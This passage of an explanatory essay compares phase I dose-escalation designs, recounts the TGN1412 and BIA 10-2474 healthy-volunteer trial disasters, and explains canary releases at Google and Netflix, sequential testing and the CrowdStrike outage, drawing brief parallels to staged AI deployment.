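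TITE-BOIN fills in missing results with their expected values. If a patient has gone a fraction t of the observation period without a DLT, the chance of one in the remaining time is approximately (1 − t) × p/(1 − p), where p is the current estimate of the DLT rate. Suppose six patients have taken a dose in a trial with a target DLT rate of 30%. Four have finished, one of them with a DLT, and two are halfway through. The finished patients give a p of 23%, so each waiting patient adds 0.15 of a DLT. The total is 1.30 DLTs in six patients, or 21.6%, and the trial may move to the next dose. If the two waiting patients were only a quarter of the way through, they would add 0.22 each, the rate would be 24.1%, and the trial would stay at the current dose.

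This calculation assumes that DLTs are spread evenly over the observation period. If most come near the end, early follow-up makes the dose look safer than it is. Trials therefore add rules for pausing. In *BE-BOIN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the trial pauses enrollment at the current dose if fewer than 51% of the patients already on it have a known result, unless the DLTs already seen require a lower dose. It also waits before moving up if any patient has completed less than a quarter of the observation period. According to *Dose finding studies for therapies with late-onset toxicities*, a TITE-BOIN trial makes its final recommendation only after every patient's follow-up is complete.

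Researchers have used few of these designs in trials with patients. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* reports a search from November 2020 that found 23 publications on methods for late side effects, but only six designs that had been used in published trials.

### How much better than 3+3?

The evidence for the newer designs comes mostly from simulations, because nobody learns the true DLT rates in a real trial. Spino, Jahnke and colleagues (2016) simulated 10,000 trials of each design, with a target DLT rate of 30%, in *Changing the Paradigm for the Treatment and Development of New Therapies for FSGS*, a paper on a rare kidney disease. When the four doses had true rates of 0%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the CRM chose the right dose 62% of the time and 3+3 did so 35% of the time. The CRM used 12 patients on average and 3+3 used 10.

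That scenario is close to the worst possible for 3+3, which rejects a dose with a 30% toxicity rate about half the time. Here, rejecting that dose meant falling back to one with no toxicity. The CRM was more accurate, but it also selected a dose that was too toxic in 27% of trials, compared with 15% for 3+3. In two of the other three scenarios, it chose the right dose only 9 to 12 percentage points more often than 3+3.

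The 2016 simulations by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, cited in the previous section for variants of 3+3, also give a broader comparison of designs. The target DLT rate was 20%, and the third dose was the right one on all three curves. The second and fourth doses had DLT rates of 4% and 71% on the steep curve, 6% and 42% on the middle one, and 9% and 34% on the flat one. Each cell shows how often a design chose the right dose, then how often it chose one that was too high.

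| Design | Steep | Middle | Flat | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 68% / 2% | 49% / 19% | 37% / 28% | 13–15 |
| 4+4 | 80% / 1% | 57% / 23% | 41% / 38% | 19–24 |
| 5+5 | 69% / 0.1% | 58% / 11% | 45% / 21% | 23–27 |
| mTPI | 76% / 1% | 63% / 14% | 45% / 26% | 21–24 (maximum) |
| BOIN | 72% / 2% | 59% / 13% | 40% / 22% | 21–24 (maximum) |
| CRM | 76% / 3% | 74% / 8% | 54% / 22% | 21–24 (maximum) |
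| EWOC | 70% / 20% | 57% / 33% | 40% / 51% | 21–24 (maximum) |

On the steep curve, 4+4 did best, even though it needs no statistics. The next dose on that curve harms 71% of patients, so almost any rule can detect the danger. BOIN beat 3+3 by 3 to 10 points, but it had about 50% more patients. On the middle and flat curves, 5+5 did about as well as BOIN with a few more patients. Only the CRM stayed clearly ahead on both, and it still missed the right dose almost half the time on the flat curve.

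EWOC's results are the most surprising, because it is designed to prevent overdoses. On the flat curve, it recommended too high a dose in 51% of trials and gave 36% of patients too high a dose, compared with 24% under 3+3. Other versions could do better, since the program that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used has a setting that raises the cap during the trial, and results also depend on the prior. A lab that adopted a 25% cap would still have to simulate its own version before relying on that figure.

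Liao and colleagues compared seven designs in 15 scenarios, with targets of 20%, 25% and 30% and up to 30 patients per trial. The 3+3 design generally chose the right dose less often than the others. The CRM did best at the 20% target but was more prone to recommend toxic doses at the two higher targets. A two-parameter model with a 25% overdose cap erred towards caution. It often stopped early when the lowest dose was the right one, because the cap ruled that dose out. Liao and colleagues' own design, a hybrid of mTPI and a fitted curve, performed best overall.

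They also ran the designs on a real trial with a limit of 33%, in which one of five patients had a DLT at dose 5 and two of six at dose 6. 3+3 would choose dose 5, while BOIN and mTPI would keep treating patients at dose 6. The models with curves estimated the DLT risk at dose 6 to be about 36% and suggested a new dose between doses 5 and 6. One patient's result accounts for the difference between these answers, and the data don't show which is right. For another real trial, of the drug AZD3514, *Continual reassessment method for dose escalation clinical trials in oncology* (James, Symeonides and colleagues, 2016) found that 3+3 and the CRM with six different skeletons all chose the same MTD.

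Statisticians keep publishing new designs. Riviere and colleagues collected 722 methodological papers published up to September 2025, about 68% of which proposed a new design or extended an old one. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model-Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*, from October 2025, describes a design that uses a table like BOIN's during the trial and fits a curve only to choose the maximum tolerated dose at the end. BE-BOIN, published in August 2026, combines TITE-BOIN with backfilling, in which new patients receive lower doses that already look safe and active while escalation continues.

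Chen and colleagues simulated BE-BOIN with a three-month observation period and two new patients a month. It found the MTD in 55% of trials, compared with 53% for TITE-BOIN and 56% for a backfill design that waits for complete results before each escalation. Trials took about 50 months with BE-BOIN and 64 with the waiting design. A CRM version found the MTD in 52% of trials and gave too high a dose to four more patients per trial than BE-BOIN. However, when the highest dose was the MTD, the CRM version found it in 87% of trials, compared with 68% for BE-BOIN. BE-BOIN, the newest design, therefore mainly saves time and barely changes accuracy.

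### Objections from doctors

Doctors have stayed with 3+3 partly out of habit, but also because the assumed curve may be wrong. Wheeler and colleagues answer that a one-parameter CRM will still settle on the right dose as patients accumulate, even if its estimates for distant doses are poor. This is less reassuring for a trial with 20 patients than for a large one. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* adds that the skeleton must be reasonable, and gives the example of guesses of 20%, 21% and 22% for three neighbouring doses, which leave the method almost unable to tell them apart. Researchers can find such faults by simulating the trial under many true curves, including unlikely ones, before the first patient arrives.

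Researchers can answer the complaint that the model is a black box more practically by working out the recommended dose for every possible result in the next few groups of patients and showing doctors the list. BOIN is even easier to inspect, because its whole table can go into the protocol. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave BOIN a "fit-for-purpose" designation in 2021, which probably helped it spread as much as any simulation did.

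Doctors may also overrule the calculation, as they did in the ssHHT trial, but their judgement can raise the dose as well as lower it. Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of rViscumin in which patient 26 had a DLT at 4,800 ng/kg. The safety committee then reviewed an earlier patient's DLT, which had resolved within a day, and decided that it no longer counted. The revised estimates allowed the next patient to receive 5,600 ng/kg, although a strict coherence rule would have forbidden an increase straight after a DLT. The trial ended with 5,600 ng/kg as the MTD and an estimated DLT rate of 16%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 44%. The committee may have been right about the earlier patient, but a rule written in advance constrains decisions much less if people can change what counts as harm after seeing the results.

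Wheeler and colleagues call a trained statistician the main requirement for a model-based trial, though free software now does the calculations. In the survey by Love and colleagues, 16% of respondents reported a bad experience with an alternative design, and some said that having to enter data in real time slowed decisions. Others had found the trials larger or slower than expected. Love and colleagues reply that a more accurate dose saves money in later, more expensive trials. Still, these designs were rare for many years. Reviews cited by Wheeler and colleagues found model-based designs in 1.6% of phase I trials published from 1991 to 2006 and 5.4% of those from 2008 to 2014.

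### Project Optimus

A more serious problem is that the CRM, EWOC and BOIN, like 3+3, assume that the highest tolerable dose is the best one. In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus to move cancer researchers away from this assumption. In its 2024 guidance, the agency encourages companies to compare two or more doses, preferably by assigning patients at random, and asks them to consider milder and later side effects, how often patients have to interrupt treatment, and what patients report.

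*Current issues in dose-finding designs* (Thall, Garrett-Mayer and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of how this assumption can lead to poor dose choices. In a CRM trial with a 30% target, a dose that harms 40% of patients ranks above one that harms 1%. If a drug has no effect on the tumour but becomes more toxic with dose, the trial will still produce an MTD. If the drug neither helps nor harms, the recommended dose will be the highest available. Brock cites a large randomised trial of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab in which two doses, one five times the other, had very similar response rates.

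Capecitabine, a breast and bowel cancer drug, shows how long it can take to revise a high dose. The FDA approved it in 1998 at 1,250 mg per square metre twice a day. By 2022, 41% of the oncologists in one survey who used it for breast or gastrointestinal cancers regularly started patients on a lower dose. That December, the FDA updated the label to include a starting dose of 1,000 mg per square metre for metastatic breast cancer.

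Newer designs weigh benefit against harm explicitly. In the BE-BOIN simulations, a patient whose tumour responds without a DLT scores 100, a response with a DLT scores 60, neither scores 40, and a DLT without a response scores 0. A dose's average score is therefore 60 times its response rate plus 40 times the share of patients without a DLT. A high dose with a 50% response rate and a 30% DLT rate would score 58. A lower dose with rates of 45% and 10% would score 63, so it would rank higher even though fewer tumours respond. Doctors have to choose the scores, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

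Even BE-BOIN can miss the best dose if it compares the wrong doses. It first finds the maximum tolerated dose (MTD), then randomly assigns 40 more patients between that dose and the one below it. In the six scenarios where one of those two doses was the best, it chose correctly 64% of the time on average. In the two scenarios where the best dose was two steps below the MTD, it chose correctly in 11% and 22% of trials.

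## The TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 trials

Doctors accept rates of severe side effects in cancer trials that would be far too high for healthy volunteers, who get no medical benefit from the drug. Two trials in healthy volunteers went badly wrong, one in London in 2006 and one in Rennes, France, in 2016. Both accidents had more to do with timing than with the cut-off for raising the dose. Staff in London gave a new drug to six men within an hour, and staff in Rennes gave volunteers another dose after one of them had gone to hospital.

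### London, March 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein made to attach to one particular molecule. It targeted CD28, which is on the surface of the immune system's T cells. The company TeGenero wanted it to multiply regulatory T cells, which damp down immune reactions. It had done so in animals with no detectable toxic effects, according to *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), a paper by the doctors who later treated the volunteers.

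TeGenero based the starting dose on tests in monkeys. Breckenridge (2006), in *The Continuing History of the Safety of Medicines*, a talk from the UK medicines regulator, gives the highest dose without adverse effects in monkeys as 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. The first human dose was 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times lower. That margin protects people only if the drug acts on human cells roughly as it does on monkey cells. The alternative is to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, using data from human cells and how much of the target the drug will occupy. Pharmacologists call this the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL). Breckenridge puts it at 0.005 mg/kg for TGN1412, so the volunteers received 20 times as much.

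The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) describes the plan for the TGN1412 trial. In each of four groups of eight men, six would receive the drug and two a placebo. The dose would rise from 0.1 mg/kg in the first group to 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg in the next three. Staff would observe each group for at least 14 days before treating the next, but the protocol set no interval between men in the same group. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned this. The committee had received a response on TeGenero's notepaper saying that the drug might trigger a release of cytokines, the proteins that drive inflammation, but that the risk was low and there would be close monitoring. But the blood samples went to an outside laboratory, and the results came back too late to help.

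On 13 March, staff gave the drug at 8:00, 8:20, 8:30, 8:40, 8:50 and 9:00, and the placebo at 8:10 and 9:10. Five of the six men on the drug developed a severe headache 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after 210 to 280 minutes. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

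### What a longer interval would have changed

The first headache can't have started before 8:50. By then four men had received the drug and the fifth was due, so even stopping at the first complaint would have spared at most two men. The table shows how many men would have received the drug before the first man showed each sign if the interval between volunteers had been different but the order of drug and placebo had stayed the same. It uses the earliest onset of headache and the latest onsets of back pain and fall in blood pressure that Suntharalingam and colleagues recorded.

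| Interval between volunteers | Headache at 50 minutes | Back pain at 95 minutes | Fall in blood pressure at 280 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (actual) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is probably the most realistic. People on a placebo get headaches too, so staff might well have continued dosing until the first man's blood pressure dropped. The second volunteer happened to receive the placebo, which doubled the gap between the first two doses of the drug. If he had received the drug, a two-hour interval would have exposed three men instead of two.

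The Royal Statistical Society recommended a "proper interval" between volunteers, long enough for problems to appear before the next person's dose. One of its suggested designs treats six pairs in turn, with one person in each pair on the drug and one on placebo, which requires five waits at each dose level. If each wait were a day, the waits would add five days to a step that already included 14 days of observation.

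### Rennes, January 2016

BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial, blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like signalling molecules, which affect pain and anxiety. A contractor, Biotrial, ran the trial. Mallet, Dubray and Dualé (2016), in *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably*, report no serious harm among volunteers who took single doses of up to 100 mg, or among others in a study of how food affects the drug. The next part of the trial tested repeated doses. Six volunteers took 50 mg a day, which is half the highest single dose but adds up to 250 mg over five days. One of them died, and the other five went to hospital.

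The first volunteer entered hospital on 10 January. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs* (2016) reports what happened next, based on the French health minister's account of an official inquiry. Biotrial did not keep itself adequately informed about his condition, and the next morning it gave the other volunteers another dose. It had not told them about the previous day's events, so they could not give informed consent to continue. Biotrial stopped the trial that afternoon, but the French medicines agency, ANSM, learned of the case only on 14 January. Mallet and colleagues report five or six daily doses, which is consistent with the first volunteer taking five and the others taking a sixth the morning after he fell ill.

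Biotrial disputed these findings, saying that the inspectors had not given it a fair chance to respond and had tried to exert pressure, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported. The inspectorate's final report, IGAS (2016), did not fault the conditions under which the authorities had approved the trial. The government later told the Assemblée nationale that the failings did not justify suspending Biotrial's licence. Bial pointed out that a separate expert report had found no breach of current rules, according to Medical Xpress (2016). If both companies largely kept to the rules, as these statements suggest, the rules needed changing.

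Experts also looked for warnings in the earlier data. ANSM's *Summary of conclusions* (February 2016) stated that the animal studies had met the requirements for starting tests in people. A more recent review, *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, describes deaths in several animal species as researchers raised the dose, and poor coordination and weakness even below toxic doses. These signs are much easier to interpret in hindsight, because researchers deliberately raise doses in animals until harm appears.

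The ANSM experts concluded that the harm went beyond the drug's intended effect. They blamed its low specificity, repeated doses well above those that fully block FAAH, and a probable gradual build-up in the brain, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Evidence from similar drugs supports this conclusion. Hundreds of people have taken other FAAH blockers without comparable events, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, and both US and European regulators decided that the toxicity was specific to BIA 10-2474.

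### The reforms

After the London trial, the UK government set up an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group's final report made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The group wanted cautious starting doses and access to independent experts for regulators. According to CORDIS, it also wanted researchers to give a first dose to one person and wait long enough for any reaction to appear. The European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on first-in-human trials in 2007 and revised it after the Rennes death. The revised version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018.

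Several of its provisions would have applied directly to the London trial. One volunteer should normally receive the drug before the rest of the group, a practice called sentinel dosing, and a second may take a placebo at the same time. Staff then observe them for a period that depends on how the drug behaves and how uncertain its effects are, and review the results before treating anyone else. The starting dose for healthy volunteers should normally be below the one expected to have a pharmacological effect. Depending on the uncertainty, researchers calculate it from the MABEL, the active dose or the highest dose that caused no harm in animals, and usually apply a safety factor.

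The agency also asks for written stopping rules. In healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group. These thresholds are much stricter than those in cancer trials, and they don't require statistical significance. The Royal Statistical Society applied Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, to the London trial, where all six men on the drug had reactions and neither of the two on the saline placebo did. The one-sided p-value was 0.036, which is only modest evidence, but nobody doubted the cause because healthy men don't develop organ failure after a saline injection. A rule that stops dosing after one serious reaction relies on the same background knowledge.

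Other provisions address the problems in Rennes. Before each dose increase, researchers must review the results from all earlier groups, including harm that appeared after the previous decision. They may extend the review period within limits set in the protocol, but shortening it requires a formal amendment. They must tell participants about serious safety problems before the next planned dose. They should also set a maximum exposure in advance, taking into account the point at which the drug fully blocks its target and a higher dose can add no benefit.

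### Waiting times and thresholds

Sentinel dosing works only if the sentinel starts far enough ahead of the other volunteers. The first Rennes volunteer apparently fell ill after five daily doses. If he had started one day before the others, they would have taken four doses by then, or three if he had started two days before. He would have had to start about five days ahead for them to avoid the drug entirely.

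The wait between groups must cover the time harm takes to appear plus the time needed to report it to someone who can stop the trial. If a new group starts every w days, harm takes L days to appear and reporting takes R days, about (L + R)/w groups will have started before the first warning arrives. In Rennes, the main problem was reporting time, because the first volunteer was already in hospital when the others took their next dose. Even time-weighted designs such as TITE-BOIN can't detect harm that has not yet appeared.

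The delay is more dangerous when each group is larger than the last. Suppose a lab gives a candidate to 1,000 users on the first day and increases the total tenfold each day. If a fault takes three days to surface and be reported, 100,000 people will be using the candidate when the first report arrives, and the next step would add 900,000 more. A 24-hour review before internal use, like the one Anthropic held for Mythos Preview, can catch only harm that appears and is reported within a day.

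Waiting longer at low doses doesn't help if the danger begins suddenly at a higher one. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* describes the Rennes result as a possible threshold effect that no one had expected from the earlier data. The trial involved 90 healthy volunteers. Even if all 84 outside the last group had taken the drug without serious harm, the rule of three could only put the rate of harm below about 3.6%, and only for the doses they took. Under the CRM, those results would also have lowered the estimated risk at higher doses.

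Clean results at lower doses prove little about whether the next dose will cross a threshold. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of having a sharp threshold somewhere on a ladder of ten doses, with a 1% chance for each dose. The drug harms nobody below the threshold and everybody at or above it. After nine clean doses, the chance that the tenth is dangerous is 0.01/(0.90 + 0.01), or 1.1%. The chance that the ladder contains a threshold at all has fallen from 10% to 1.1%, but the chance that it lies at the tenth dose has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1%. Researchers can reduce the risk of the next step only with smaller steps, fewer people at each new dose, or knowledge of how the drug works.

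### Are two accidents enough to slow every trial?

Trials in healthy volunteers are usually safe, and two disasters in ten years are weak evidence for slowing all of them. The Royal Statistical Society cites industry figures of 171 serious adverse events among 81,471 healthy volunteers from 1992 to 2000, or about 1 in 480. Breckenridge spoke of the good safety record of phase I trials even after the TGN1412 trial in London. Slowing trials also delays useful drugs for patients.

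However, the average combines drugs with different risks. The Society estimated that the London trial was one of at most 60 recent UK trials of biological drugs in healthy volunteers, which gives an event rate of at least 1.7% per trial. This estimate is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for one event in 60 trials is 0.04% to 9%. The Society also pointed out that the London design was typical. In the placebo-controlled first-in-human trials it examined, the median first group had eight volunteers, six of them on the drug. The good safety record therefore came mostly from drugs that were safe at the doses tested, and is little evidence of how well the design would limit harm from a dangerous drug.

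Sentinel dosing reduces the number of people harmed in each accident, but not the number of accidents. If 1 trial in 60 would injure all six people in its first group, treating one person first spares an average of one person for every 12 trials. A one-day wait in each of four groups adds four days per trial, or 48 days of delay for each person spared. If only 1 trial in 2,000 is that dangerous, the total delay rises to 1,600 days for each person spared, but no single drug arrives more than four days later. The planned observation periods between groups in the London trial already totaled 42 days.

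The objection is stronger against long waits, such as dosing the first volunteer in every repeated-dose group five days before the others. That would add a month to a trial with six such groups. But the European Medicines Agency ties the length of the wait to the uncertainty about the drug, and lets researchers omit sentinel dosing if they can justify it scientifically.

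## Canary releases at Google and Netflix, and the CrowdStrike outage

Software engineers also release changes in steps, and they have two advantages over the researchers in London and Rennes. A busy website gives them thousands of observations a minute, and they can usually restore the old version quickly if the new one fails. The canary release, named after the caged birds that miners used to detect gas, relies on both advantages. It catches common faults within minutes but needs very large amounts of traffic to catch rare ones. It can't catch faults in changes that bypass it, as customers of the security company CrowdStrike discovered in July 2024.

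### Candidate and control

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's workbook on running reliable services, describes sending a small share of traffic to the candidate while the rest of the service keeps running the old version as the control. Engineers compare the two over the same period. They switch the candidate's traffic back to the old version if it does much worse, and increase its share if it does about as well.

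The control has to run at the same time as the new version because traffic changes from hour to hour. Suppose a service fails 0.5% of requests at weekends and 1% on weekdays, when it is busier. A team that replaces the whole service on Monday morning and compares its failure rate with Sunday's will see failures double, even if the new version is harmless. If on Friday night the team releases a version that doubles the failure rate, failures will stay at 1% over the weekend and the comparison will show nothing wrong.

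Even a simultaneous control can mislead, because the two versions usually share databases and networks. If a faulty candidate slows a shared database, both versions may get worse while the difference between them stays small. Google therefore advises teams to check metrics against absolute limits as well as against the control. A candidate's answer can also change what the user asks next, and that second request may go to the control.

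The canary must last long enough to receive typical traffic. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only overnight will miss them. For slow jobs such as video encoding, it should last at least as long as one job, and the same reasoning applies to an AI agent that works on one task for hours. But a team that releases 20 times a day can't wait a week for each result, and Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because their effects may mix.

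Google suggests that engineers track perhaps a dozen metrics at most, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor use is a poor one because it can rise without affecting anybody. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and a metric counts errors over the past hour, engineers may blame the candidate for errors that happened before it started. Google recommends beginning with a very small share and checking for obvious signs such as crashes, then using a larger share to look for subtler problems.

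Some teams test a candidate on copies of real requests and discard its answers, which spares users from its mistakes. The traffic is realistic, but the candidate and the live version can interfere with each other if they share stored data. Artificial traffic has a similar problem, and on a billing system it could trigger charges to real customers.

### Automatic verdicts

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated canary comparisons for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. One tool deploys the candidate, and a separate service, CAS, checks whether it is meaningfully worse than the control. CAS needs at least five minutes of data and returns a pass or a fail. It gives no confidence score because the developers didn't want each team to invent its own rule for acting on one.

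A candidate fails if it fails any check, so adding metrics adds false holds. With 12 independent checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless candidate would fail 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% of the time. CAS reduces this problem by learning to ignore checks that often fail during ordinary releases. But if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, CAS eventually stops flagging the danger. When it has no history for a metric, it starts with the most lenient setting.

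Engineers can also overrule the verdict. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers ignored a failed canary and released a broken version, partly because they distrusted complicated automation. They estimate that CAS has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they found noticeably more such outages among groups that didn't use it, although those groups may have differed in other ways. The CAS team considered deliberately ignoring some failed verdicts to measure the benefit, but concluded that outages vary too much in severity for this to give a clear answer.

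### The error budget

Engineers set a reliability target for each service, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully over a month. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. Suppose a faulty candidate fails 20% of the requests it receives. The service's overall failure rate is 20% if the candidate serves all the traffic, but 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% if it serves only 5%.

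Over a 30-day month with steady traffic, a 0.1% budget equals about 43 minutes of complete outage. If engineers take 30 minutes to notice the fault and restore the old version, a full release uses the equivalent of six minutes of outage, or 14% of the budget. The 5% canary uses 18 seconds, or 0.7%. A service that does better than its target can run canaries continuously. For example, if it normally succeeds on 99.95% of requests and the target is 99.9%, it can always send 0.05% of its traffic to candidates and still meet the target, even if they fail every request.

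Engineers need separate error counts for each version because the extra 1% of failures may look like ordinary noise on a graph of the whole service. A failure rate of one request in five would be obvious in the candidate's own count.

### How much traffic a canary needs

Google assumes that engineers detect a fault equally quickly with or without a canary. This is reasonable for a version that fails 20% of requests, but subtler faults take more data to detect, and a small canary collects data slowly. If the control's failure rate is p₁ and the candidate's is p₂, the number of requests needed for each version is approximately

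n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a worse candidate, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of detecting the fault if it exists. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% therefore takes 8.564 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,500, requests for each version.

The table compares a website with an internal tool. The website handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 5% of them to each of the two versions being compared. The tool handles 1,000 tasks a day and splits them equally between the two versions.

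| Rise in failure rate | Requests per version | Time on the website | Time on the internal tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,500 | 50 seconds | 5 days |
| 1% to 1.1% | 178,000 | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 257,000 | 1 hour 26 minutes | 17 months |
| 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.6 million | 14 hours | 14 years |

In every row where the rate doubles, the test needs about 25 failures from the control and 50 from the candidate. These counts take longer to accumulate when failures are rarer.

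Sending less traffic to a canary hardly changes how many people a fault harms before the test detects it, but it does reduce the harm done while engineers react. If a fault raises the failure rate from 1% to 2% and the test needs 2,500 requests to detect it, about 25 extra requests fail, whether the canary gets 5% of traffic and takes 50 seconds to receive them or gets 50% and takes five seconds. If engineers then need ten minutes to react, the 5% canary causes another 300 extra failures and the 50% canary causes 3,000.

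### Repeated checking

Those sample sizes are valid only if engineers run the test once, after collecting all the data. But engineers want to know about a bad release as soon as possible. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes developers at Netflix who, for this reason, took tests designed to be run once and ran them repeatedly during a canary. This practice, known as peeking, produces many false alarms.

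Suppose the two versions are identical, and engineers use a two-sided 5% test, which raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Five checks on separate data would give at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of the time. Here each check reuses the data from earlier ones, so the rate is lower, but five equally spaced checks still give about 14%, nearly three times the intended rate. Ten checks give about 19%, 20 give 25% and 100 give 37%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain, because random variation will eventually push the difference past any fixed number of standard errors.

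Peeking can also cause false promotions. If a team is allowed to promote a candidate at the first check that looks good, a harmful candidate has several chances to pass by luck.

Lindon and colleagues measured the problem by simulating 100 canaries in which both versions were identical. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. Two standard tests, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and the Mann–Whitney, gave false alarms in 64 and 57 of the canaries, respectively. The sequential test that Lindon and colleagues propose gave none.

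If a team knows in advance that it will check five times, it can use a 1% test each time, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%. With many checks, each test has to be very strict, and the method doesn't work when the number of checks is unknown. Sequential tests solve this problem. The best-known family goes back to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s.

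### Netflix's sequential test

The Netflix method compares whole distributions instead of averages. One of its main measures is the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. Suppose every video used to start in 2 seconds, and a new version starts 95% of them in 1.5 seconds and 5% in 11.5 seconds. The average is still 2 seconds, so comparing averages would not reveal the long waits. An extra second also matters more to viewers with slow connections, who may already be close to giving up.

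For each version, Lindon and colleagues plot the share of videos that start within each possible delay. If the candidate's curve is at least as high as the control's everywhere, the candidate is no worse for anyone who prefers shorter delays, however strong that preference is. The measured curves are uncertain, so the method draws a band around each one. It raises an alarm if the candidate's band falls entirely below the control's at any delay. Where engineers expect no change, it can raise an alarm when the bands separate in either direction.

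For a single check on n observations, with error rate α, the band extends above and below the measured curve by

ε = √[ln(2/α) ÷ 2n]

This band has a 1 − α chance of containing the true curve, but only at one sample size chosen beforehand. Lindon and colleagues replace it with a confidence sequence, a series of bands with a 1 − α chance of containing the true curve at every sample size at once. They use a formula from Howard and Ramdas:

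ε = 0.85 × √{[ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)] ÷ n}

where e is 2.718. Engineers can check this band after every observation without raising the overall false-alarm rate above α.

Because engineers can check a confidence sequence at any time, its band has to be wider than the band for a single check. With 10,000 observations per version and an overall error rate of 5%, a single check can detect a gap of 3.0 percentage points between the curves. With the same data, the confidence sequence can only detect a gap of 5.7 points, and it would need nearly four times as much data to detect the smaller gap. Engineers can still catch a severe fault sooner with the confidence sequence, because they don't have to wait for a planned end date.

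A test that stops only when it finds a fault might run forever on a good candidate, so Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule. The developer chooses the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and the canary passes once the confidence band for the difference between the two curves lies within that tolerance. This is similar to a non-inferiority margin, because the data must rule out a large difference, and failing to find one is not enough.

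The rule also limits how long the test can run. At a 5% error rate, the test needs at most about 52,000 observations per version for a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and at most about 1.3 million for a tolerance of 1 point. If a lab recorded only whether each task caused harm, and set a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the maximum would be about 14 billion. These bands don't narrow when the event is rare, so they are badly suited to rare harms. A sequential test designed for counts of failures needs far fewer observations.

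Netflix compares counts using the times between events. In one case study, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. Successful starts arrived less often from the candidate, and the test detected the difference at the 1% level in 11.08 seconds. In the other, a change to the app lengthened the delay before videos began, and the test detected it in about 65 seconds. After 100 seconds, the 99% confidence interval for the increase in delay was 11 to 255 milliseconds at the median and 51 to 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile (the delay that a quarter of starts exceed).

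Netflix's earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more to detect either fault. However, the method's developers chose to report these two successes, which don't show how often it misses a fault. For counts, the method also assumes that the pattern of events stays constant during the test. Lindon and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a canary lasting seconds or minutes, but acknowledge that it probably fails for rarely used devices, where the test takes longer and viewing habits change while it runs.

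### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon. Its sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious error there can crash the whole computer. In 2024 the company updated the sensor in two ways. New versions of its code went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind of update consisted of data files called Rapid Response Content, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike only ran each file through an automatic validator before sending it to everyone.

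CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these content updates a day. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional hearing that they went "to all customers in one session", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). At about 4,000 updates a year, a fault in one of every 10,000 updates would appear about once every two and a half years and reach every customer at once.

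CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a kind of content file that the company introduced in February 2024. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. At first this caused no trouble, because every file had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the sensor did not try to read the missing one. On 19 July, a new file specified something to match in that field. The validator checked the file as if the sensor would supply all 21 values, so the file passed. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed.

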